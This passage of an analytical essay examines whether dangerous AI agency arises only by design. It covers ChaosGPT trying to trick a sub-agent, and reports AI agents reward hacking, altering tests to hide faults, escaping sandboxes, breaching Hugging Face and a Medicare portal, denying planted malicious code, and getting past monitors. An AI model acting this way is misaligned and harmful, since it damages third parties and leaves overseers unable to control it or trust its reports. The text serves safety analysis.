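P(at least one) = q × (1 - (1 - p/q)^n)
```

| Operators | Chance of at least one, if independent | Chance of at least one, with a shared model |
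|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |

However many operators there are, the chance can't rise above q. This supports the deliberate-design premise, because q depends largely on the developer, but it is only partly reassuring. With 100,000 operators, the expected number of dangerous agents is one in both columns, so sharing a model replaces one likely case with a one-in-ten chance of about ten at once. The limit also applies to only one model, and each new model brings another chance of a weakness. Operators can also switch models. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, the smaller GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4o, especially at web crawling, where GPT-4o's constraints had hindered it.

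The formula also gives every operator the same p, but most people would never try to build a dangerous agent and a few might be determined to. Suppose 99,999 operators have a p of zero and one is certain to succeed. The average p is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of at least one dangerous agent is now 100 per cent. The risk therefore depends more on what the most reckless person can do than on how careful people are on average.

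If the model isn't capable enough, the number of operators makes no difference. Each operator's chance of success, p, is zero, even for the person trying hardest, so 1 − (1 − p)^n is also zero however large n is. That is a fair description of what happened in the spring of 2023.

### The first public trial

*BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes the origins of two hobby projects that appeared within days of each other, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small company in Edinburgh that applied video-game techniques to other fields, put AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. In Seattle, the venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company, which led him to build BabyAGI. Nakajima told Kahn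 that he was mainly an investor, was new to GitHub and was surprised when other developers started running his code.

*BabyAGI* had only 105 lines of code, or 140 with comments and blanks, according to the project's own description. An operator entered an objective and a first task. The program then had the model work on a task, propose new ones and put the list in order, and it stored the results in an outside database that served as memory. AutoGPT was larger and could also browse the web, save files and run code it had written.

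BabyAGI's history is a test of Karnofsky's distinction between calculating an action and executing it. Kahn reports that Nakajima's original version displayed plans but didn't carry them out, which made it close to a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Nakajima's decision to leave out that step didn't stop other developers from adding it. Within weeks, several had published versions that acted on the internet, and none of them had trained GPT-4.

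*GPT-4 invalidates the Turing test*, an essay from around the same time in the newsletter Gray Mirror, argued that letting language models act on their own as agents would be "reckless, pointless and stupid", and so "No one would do it". Users did it anyway in April 2023, although it was probably pointless for most of them.

One AutoGPT user went further and set up an agent called ChaosGPT, gave it goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality, and ran it in "continuous" mode, so that it would keep going until it had finished. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) describes the video that the user posted. The agent searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found an article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It also started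 a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons. When that agent replied that it was focused on peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching by itself. When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT had posted only two tweets, from an account with 19 followers.

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT itself ran on GPT-3.5, through OpenAI's official service. If so, the same model refused to research weapons in one part of the harness while planning the destruction of humanity in another, and the difference was the text the harness gave it. The refusal therefore gives little reason to rely on trained refusals once somebody else writes the prompts.

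OpenAI could also stop an agent by banning it from its service. A reader's comment on Herd's post imagined OpenAI doing this to a later AutoGPT that had broken into a supercomputer cluster. In 2023 a ban would have stopped nearly all of these agents. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told Kahn that most of them relied on paid calls to OpenAI, but that people might later be able to run them on free models as good as GPT-4.

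### Why the agents failed

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had so far accomplished "nothing, absolutely nothing". He then qualified this, since a few people had found it useful for market research. Otherwise, he wrote, AutoGPT got distracted, got stuck in loops and left tasks unfinished, and the reported successes were mostly things GPT-4 could do in an ordinary chat.

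*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) lists several weaknesses of such agents, including a lack of long-term memory, a limit on how much text the model could take in, and a lack of firm control over its behaviour. The models weren't good enough either. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that GPT-4 completed only 14 per cent of the tasks in WebArena, a test that uses realistic websites, and that small faults such as timeouts and permission errors compounded over long sequences of steps. If an agent can't recover from its errors, LeCun's formula for tokens also applies to steps. Such an agent, if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, will finish a 100-step task less than 1 per cent of the time.

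Cost was another limit. BabyAGI's description included a warning that running it continuously could lead to heavy use of the paid service. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that the most immediate risk was an accidental bill from OpenAI. But he also thought such agents were potentially much more powerful than language models alone and could be hard to control.

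### What people concluded

Sceptics took the failures as a sign that something basic was missing. As Mowshowitz recounts it, Sarah Constantin argued that a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stay fixed as that model changes, and that AI was far from having either. She didn't expect such an agent in the 2020s and thought it unlikely in the 2030s. Mowshowitz replied that people all over the internet would build one after years of tinkering.

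He was nevertheless pleased that the trial had happened. He worried about an "agent overhang", in which nobody builds agents until models are extremely capable, and then someone wraps a loop around one and has a powerful agent overnight. If people were going to build agents anyway, he thought it better that they start with weak models and make their mistakes early. He wrote that humanity had been asked not to build agents and that it "Didn't go great". A reader objected, reasonably, that hardly anyone had asked. Safety researchers had put up little resistance, and people working on policy weren't calling for a ban. The events of 2023 show how people behave when nothing stops them, and a law might have changed that.

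Others found the design reassuring. An agent like BabyAGI keeps its goal and plans in plain English, where anyone can read them. Herd, who found ChaosGPT bone-chilling, thought this might make such agents easier to understand and direct. In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built by repeatedly calling a language model make a catastrophe less likely, partly because their behaviour is predictable. That may well be true when the operator means well, but ChaosGPT's operator gave it harmful goals that were just as easy to read.

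The trial showed that people with no connection to the developer will turn a model into an agent almost as soon as they can, and that at least one of them will give it a terrible goal, even if only to make a video. It couldn't show how dangerous such agents would be with better models, and it gives little evidence of how many people operate them. AutoGPT had 187,900 stars on GitHub by November 2026, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026), but a star is a bookmark, and many of the people who added one may never have run the program.

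### The same failures with better models

Herd later gave two main reasons why progress was slower at first than he had expected. Models didn't reason well step by step until developers trained them specifically to do so, and agents couldn't read web pages reliably until developers gave them vision. Both remedies came mostly from the laboratories. This supports the deliberate-design premise more than anything that happened in 2023 does, because the hobbyists had a loop, tools and a memory but still needed the developers to make a better model.

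But the developers then sold that model to everyone. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that these horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher wrote that forecasts for software engineering made in mid-January for the whole of 2026 already felt much too conservative a month later.

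An agent with a long time horizon can't necessarily do the work of an experienced employee. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks used to measure horizons are self-contained and well specified, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, rather than an expert who knew the project. Still, an AutoGPT user in 2023 would have been delighted with an agent as good as a competent freelancer.

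The old faults persist. *ElderBench* (2026) examined 63 failed runs by AutoGLM, an agent that operates a phone, and attributed a third of them to poor planning or losing track of progress. The agent repeated steps it had finished or carried on after reaching its goal, much as AutoGPT used to. *DuMateBench* (2026), which tests agents on complex office-style work, found that Claude Code would benefit from keeping better track of what the task requires. But AutoGLM also completed about half of its 130 tasks, and agents can now do useful work despite these failures.

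Unreliability offers less protection when it is easy to try again. An agent that succeeds at a task half the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A 50 per cent success rate may be useless to an honest user who needs the accounts to be right the first time, but someone who needs a break-in to work only once can tolerate nine failures, provided that none of them alerts the target.

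## The case that laboratories produce it without intending to

Hobbyists built AutoGPT and BabyAGI, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect laboratories to produce dangerous agency too, whether or not anyone there wants it. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, they argue that developers grow AIs rather than craft them. Engineers choose the training process, which shapes how the model behaves. They think training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it "more driven" and more like an agent.

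Yudkowsky and Soares give small examples of unintended behavior. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing the expected answers into its code or by altering the tests, and some users found that it hid these cheats in other files. Nobody at Anthropic had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the training method, which rewards any cheating that goes undetected. They also mention OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, and GPT-4, which claimed to have a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it.

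Yudkowsky and Soares describe habits that training leaves behind, whereas Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence is about what a capable planner would work out for itself. Drexler could answer Bostrom that a planner with a bounded task has no use for more power, but a habit of getting around obstacles can show up in any task that has an obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also casts doubt on LeCun's "We set their goals", because developers directly set a reward, and a model can learn to earn it in ways they never considered.

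### What the reward pays for

Reinforcement learning on long tasks works roughly like this:

1. The model, running in a harness, attempts a task many times.
2. A program called a grader scores each result, for example by checking whether some code passes its tests.
3. Training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely next time.

In the simplest version, the grader looks only at the result and not at how the agent got there. Suppose a task needs a file that is missing. The agent can say so and stop, which earns a reward of r, or it can look for a way round the problem. The workaround succeeds with probability s and then earns 1, unless the grader spots the cheat, with probability d, and gives it nothing. On average, the workaround pays better if

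```
s × (1 - d) > r
```

If the grader rewards only finished tasks, the reward for stopping, r, is zero. If a workaround succeeds one time in twenty and the grader catches nine cheats in ten, the average reward for trying it is 0.005, which is still more than the agent gets for stopping. Better detection therefore weakens the incentive to cheat without reversing it. A penalty for cheating would help if the grader caught enough of it. The developer could also raise r, but an agent that is rewarded for stopping on any task will learn to give up on the hard ones, so somebody has to know which tasks are impossible.

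The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from OpenAI, which reviewed its training records after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its technical report describes an agent that had to recreate a software library it could test but not see. The agent found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the original and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social-media post a particular time on a site that had no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, took control of the machine and changed the time from there, which also earned a reward. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

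OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but finds it difficult, at the scale of its training runs, to make sure that every problem has a legitimate solution. It adds that a hidden shortcut is sometimes what people want from an intelligent agent. A grader that checks only the finished task can't distinguish a good shortcut, such as finding a missing software package on another site, from a bad one, such as finding someone's password there. The training teaches the agent to keep going, and nobody can list in advance every situation where it should stop.

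### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, among other things.

The agents' assignment was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it switched off some of their safeguards and relied on sandboxes to keep them off the internet. Trouble had started during training, two months earlier:

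- In May, some agents couldn't reach files that their tasks required. One left a note in Artifactory, the in-house store from which agents fetched software, asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board.
- By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. In late June, agents gave themselves administrator rights over it, and on 4 July their heavy use knocked it offline.
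- OpenAI repaired the store and resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day, agents rebuilt the message board by putting messages in the names of folders, and got back onto the internet.
- On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

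Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. Moyo (2026), in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*, quotes the company's statement that an autonomous agent system drove the attack "end-to-end". Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI connected the two the next day when the stolen credentials matched.

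OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents wanted to get the answers from Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

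OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes extracts from the agents' reasoning. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and added, "Yet goal solution." Another hesitated to run code on real servers until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

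Most of the agents already had their flags, because the code on the internet showed how to work them out. They carried on because they had read that the grader also checked whether a flag came from exploiting the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

This evidence counts against Drexler's point about bounded tasks. Finding a flag is about as bounded as a goal can be, yet the agents still collected passwords, administrator accounts and other people's computers. A bounded task has a natural end only if the agent can finish it or is willing to give up.

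### A wiki, a health portal and some government forms

One might expect hacking in ExploitGym, which is a hacking test, but the agent that got into an Australian government site a few weeks earlier was doing research. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

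The portal's server had a flaw that let anyone give it instructions through the public reporting page. The agent used the flaw to read parts of the internal program files and settings, list other files and leave a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian government confirmed the agent had obtained both public and non-public files.

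Nobody noticed the breach until August, when OpenAI found it during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, OpenAI notified the agency that runs the portal by writing to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The company apologised for both the intrusion and its handling of it in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

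OpenAI's agents did a different kind of damage to a small German site in the style of Wikipedia. According to Townsend (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, they made 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, or 165 to 200 a day, and evaded the moderator's attempts to remove their posts. It is hard to believe that OpenAI asked them to fill a stranger's wiki. The habit that produced the message board may explain why they did. OpenAI says that agents in training would leave notes in outside systems, usually as a form of memory, and that other agents would find them and reply. Townsend also thinks the agents' tactics resembled those in the Hugging Face breach.

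Anthropic's agents have misbehaved in similar ways. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published by Anthropic in October, groups the cases the company had found into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request. It also stopped giving agents live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

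These incidents are minor next to the Hugging Face breach, but they may be more informative about everyday agents. Any office agent meets obstacles like a paywall or a limit on a web tool, and some of these cases arose while Anthropic's staff were using Claude for their own work.

### Planned agency, unplanned harm

Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incidents count heavily against the intended-harm reading, that a system is dangerous only if somebody means it to do harm. They don't count against the assembly reading, that a system is dangerous only if somebody builds agency into it, because OpenAI built its agents on purpose. It trained the model to persist, gave it a command line and let some agents work for far longer than its products allow.

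The deliberate-design premise survives too, at least as worded, because the developer did design the agency. But it is no longer very reassuring, because the argument also needs its third premise, that developers won't build dangerous agency or that others can stop them, and OpenAI built some without recognising it as dangerous. LeCun advised against building a system "if you realize it's not safe", but OpenAI had signs of trouble from late May and didn't realise what they meant until July. Pinker thought it implausible that clever people would hand power to an AI without testing it first. He may be right, but the Hugging Face breach happened during testing.

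Some of the agency was unplanned. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes the habit spread to settings where that tool was switched off. A few agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for what they called the "swarm". A defender of the argument can fairly say that all this grew out of agency OpenAI had designed, but a developer that chooses to build an agent still needs to know roughly how much agency it will get.

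The incidents don't fully support Yudkowsky and Soares either. They claim that drive appears whatever the makers want, but OpenAI wanted persistence and got it, though also in the wrong places. Developers also seem able to reduce unwanted tendencies. In an assessment discussed below, Anthropic found that one of the worrying tendencies in its models had generally declined from one production model to the next, and that adding training on good conduct reduced it.

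Unintended dangerous behavior can also occur when someone other than the developer is running the agent. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project during one of the institute's safety tests. According to *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), the agent researched the project's maintainers and set up fake accounts, based on real people, to lobby one of them. When a bystander pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it. Neither Anthropic, which had trained the model, nor the institute, which was running the test, had planned this.

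### The reply that these were engineering faults

A defender of the original argument can say that all this is mostly evidence of careless test environments and proves very little about AI. On this view, OpenAI put models with reduced safeguards in an environment with a poorly secured software store and gave them puzzles that may have had no solution, so the remedy is better test infrastructure.

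There is evidence for this. In OpenAI's later experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell, in some cases by a factor of more than a hundred, when they ran with the harness and instructions that OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It has since tightened its sandboxes, and it is training models to say when a task is broken and stop, which means raising r in the formula above. Anthropic has made similar repairs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

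The reply looks strongest for incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the engineering view that "the cause was not a model deciding to break out." In July, Anthropic similarly described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

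By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. Its researchers re-examined the worst case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. The researchers reran the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted almost the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the history of the task were much more likely to recognise a real system.

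Anthropic concluded that the model had been reasoning towards the answer that let it continue. A second model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. The fault in the network gave these models the opportunity but doesn't explain why they took it.

The fixes also have gaps. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it also accepted the model's talk of a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't shown how severe the problem was, and the company couldn't find a single root cause in the training.

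Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during a hacking evaluation. It found six in which Claude attacked real systems, or one in 23,500. That rate is low for a single run, but a million runs would produce about 43 attacks. Ordinary users rarely ask for a cyberattack, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The Medicare agent is an exception, because its task was to look up health spending.

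If the engineering reply is right, incidents should become rarer as sandboxes and monitors improve, even as models get more capable. Agents should also stop when they meet a clear boundary during ordinary work. The reply would look doubtful if newer models kept finding new holes, or if agents kept getting round restrictions that were working as intended. The early figures are mixed. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, the test doesn't show what they would do if they mistook real surroundings for simulated ones.

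METR's investigation of the Claude incidents may help, since Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. But even if the engineers succeed completely, someone who runs the same model in a different harness won't have the laboratory's sandboxes or instructions.

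## How much memory, tools and loops add to a model

Someone who replaces a laboratory's harness with another may get an agent that is more capable as well as less supervised. The first real dispute about the deliberate-design premise is over how much more capable. The premise is doubtful if a harness can give a model capabilities well beyond those its developer tested.

### Counting a harness as extra training

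An early approach was to ask how much extra training a harness is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called this the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which the computation spent on training would have to grow to improve a model as much as some added technique does. If C is the computation that trained the model, and C′ is what it would take to train a model that does equally well without the technique, then

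```
compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
```

Toolformer, for example, was a fairly small model trained a little further to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had no tools and took about 21 times as many operations to train (3.1 × 10²³). On those tests, then, the tools helped at least as much as a twentyfold increase in training would have. They did not help with translation, even though one of them was a translator.

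Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gain from a harness alone. GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of programming problems when it ran in LATS, a harness that explores many actions and learns from failed attempts. Training GPT-4 took about ten times as much computation, so the gain was above 10, though LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem. Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20.

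These figures are out of date, and they don't measure how much an outsider could add with a harness, because many of the techniques, including Toolformer, involved further training. Developers have also built some of the other techniques into their models. Prompting a model to think step by step had a gain above 9 on many tests of older models, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer ones, and developers now train models to reason that way without prompting.

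The measure also fails for the tasks that matter most here. A model on its own can't play Minecraft or operate laboratory equipment, so there is no C′ to estimate. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tried to predict how such techniques would develop, but found the existing data insufficient and called for direct experiments.

### Same model, different harness

Researchers have since run many such experiments. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine sets of tasks, with 21,730 runs, and compared harnesses on some of those sets. On CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data, a harness written for that job beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons. On a set of software repairs, a specialised harness won 11 of 12.

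Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench Hard when the leaderboard's team ran it in a harness called CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78 per cent, which rose to 95 per cent after the team corrected grading errors. But the older Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points better in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code. The team's account, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

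Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, repaired the test, leaving 39 tasks, and ran three models in three harnesses each:

| Model | Developer's own harness | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

The models' reasoning settings also varied, though not between GPT-5.4's first two scores. Opus 4.5's gap has shrunk from 36 points to less than 8, or three tasks, so faults in the original test had probably exaggerated it. But GPT-5.4 solved 17 fewer of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent than in Codex. One reason is that in CORE-Agent it often tried to read answers from chart images, which it almost never did in Codex. This worked well when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had given up on the code.

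Results on software repair look quite different. SWE-bench is a collection of real faults in published programs, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) separates each entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard into a model and a harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, appeared in nine harnesses and fixed between 34 and 63 per cent of the faults, depending on the harness. The spread is much narrower with newer models. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports that Opus 4.5 reached 76.8 per cent with mini-SWE-agent, a harness of roughly a hundred lines, and 77.6 per cent with a far more elaborate one.

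METR found something similar on longer tasks. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. One of these, ReAct, does little more than the folder agent's loop. METR resampled its results many times to allow for chance. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5 per cent.

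Many programmers would find this hard to believe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement in AI's practical abilities between April and December 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex rather than from better models. Both could be right, because people mostly use those products interactively, correcting the agent as it goes, whereas METR's agents work alone. But METR's conditions are more relevant to the question of dangerous agency.

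*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that harnesses don't necessarily matter less as models improve. Starace had predicted, before collecting any data, that they would. The experiment ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One harness was a plain loop, one wrote a plan before acting, and one split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points, more than it changed the scores of the smaller Claude models. GPT-5.5's score changed by only 6 points.

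Opus 4.7's 28 points probably overstate what a clever loop can do. The figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. The plain loop also had different web tools from the other two harnesses. And Starace switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a harness that made them plan may only have restored what they normally do themselves.

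### What a bad harness wastes

Most of these results make sense if a model can use most of its skill in a decent simple loop but less of it in a poor harness. GPT-5.4 was the same model in CORE-Agent, but it followed a worse route to the answer. Nadgir and colleagues found that it could solve each of the 39 tasks in at least one harness.

If so, the danger is that an outsider builds a harness much better than the one the developer tested with. The spread between the best and worst harness doesn't measure that danger, because a developer that tests GPT-5.4 in a good harness won't have underestimated what it can do in a bad one. The repaired CORE-Bench gives little sign of outsiders doing much better. The only outside harness to beat a developer's own did so with Opus 4.6, by three tasks, which could easily be chance. But the developer's harness already scores over 90 per cent on this test,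 which leaves almost no room for an outsider to improve on it.

There is also no true percentage of an agent's skill that comes from its harness, because what the harness adds depends on the model, and vice versa. *Coding Agents Have Converged* tries to estimate the two contributions separately by giving each model and each harness a fixed number of points. It finds a range of 48 points between models and 38 between harnesses. The fit is almost perfect, but with 16 adjustable numbers and only 20 results to match, a close fit was almost guaranteed. Adding the contributions is also misleading at the extremes, since a model can't repair software without a loop, and a loop can't do so without a model.

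### The expensive step and the cheap one

It makes more sense to ask how much work each part takes and who does it. Reid and colleagues argue that a harness isn't enough unless the developer has also trained the model with reinforcement learning. That training works best in software, where code either passes its tests or doesn't. Agents still struggle in law, where checking an answer takes a qualified person, and in long-range planning, where nobody can say what the best plan would have been. The choice of harness matters less on SWE-bench than it used to, perhaps because developers have trained models so heavily on software tasks that a harness of a hundred lines of code is enough.

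Adding memory, tools and loops to a model usually costs far less than training it. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computation for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million. Some of the techniques they examined required further training, which usually cost less than 1 per cent of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent, which for GPT-4 would be $5,000. If a harness needs no further training, the only expenses are the labour of writing it and the fees for running the model.

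Adding memory, tools and a loop to a model now takes little work because the developer has already done the harder work of training it. Anyone who writes a loop like AutoGPT's today can run it on the kind of model that AutoGPT's users lacked in 2023.

The developer's share of the work gives the deliberate-design premise some support, and developers' influence may be growing. *CORE-Bench is solved* suggests that independent harness-builders will fall behind if laboratories tune their models to their own harnesses. Outsiders could then add less, but they could still run the developer's harness with their own goals and permissions.

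The argument is reassuring only if developers hold back. To keep dangerous agents from existing, a laboratory would have to do more than leave out the loop. It would have to avoid training models that plan well, use tools and recover from errors. But customers pay for these skills, and all the leading laboratories now train for them on purpose. Once such a model is on sale, developers have already met the argument's condition that they design agents to be dangerous.

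Davidson and colleagues recommended a more modest restraint, a "safety buffer". A developer would add protective measures before a model became dangerously capable, to allow for improvements that others would find after release. The size of the buffer depends on how much a better harness can add to the model's capabilities.

### Notes from harmless sessions

So far this has been about skill. An operator's additions can also change how safely a model behaves, and memory is the best-studied case.

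Memory doesn't always make an agent more competent. In *FromPitch2Board* (2026), a long football-management simulation, three ready-made harnesses tended to beat one that kept nothing between steps, and changing the harness made more difference than switching between the two models tested. But giving Claude Code continuity between sessions left one of its two scores unchanged and, if anything, lowered the other.

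In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects an agent's conduct, using five Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In each experiment, the agent first did a harmless job for a scripted user and wrote itself a note. The harness then loaded the note into a fresh session with a different task, and Liang and colleagues compared what the agent did with what the same model did without a note.

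In one experiment, an agent first did coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The later tasks were simulations with much higher stakes, and each contained a problem that the agent would find if it checked, or that required asking the user first. Without notes from the coding chores, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 went ahead unsafely in less than 1 per cent of runs. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 per cent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the kind of task. In one simulation, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. The notes increased unsafe behaviour just as much in tasks from everyday life, even though they came only from coding chores.

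For example, suppose the folder agent's user says that it needn't ask before moving files. A careful note would read "Don't ask before moving files in Downloads", and a careless one "Don't ask for confirmation". If one in five later tasks is about something else and ought to involve asking, an agent that follows the careless note literally will go wrong in a fifth of its tasks, while one that follows the careful note won't go wrong in any. Liang and colleagues rated 93 per cent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had actually said. Better notes wouldn't entirely solve the problem, though. The two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of runs when the harness loaded the full transcript of the first session instead of a note.

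Other harmless sessions had other effects:

- Some users asked for kindness after a painful event. Sonnet 4.6 then preferred the weaker of two poems, which it believed to be the user's own, 55 per cent of the time, up from 21.
- Some users complained that uncritical feedback had let them down. Opus 4.7 then found flaws in 60 per cent of sound arguments, up from about 1.
- Some agents spent ten sessions updating software tests that really were out of date. They then faced correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave strangers an administrator's rights. In the cases that involved security, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.7 altered the test to hide the fault in 77 to 80 per cent of runs, against at most 15 per cent without memory.

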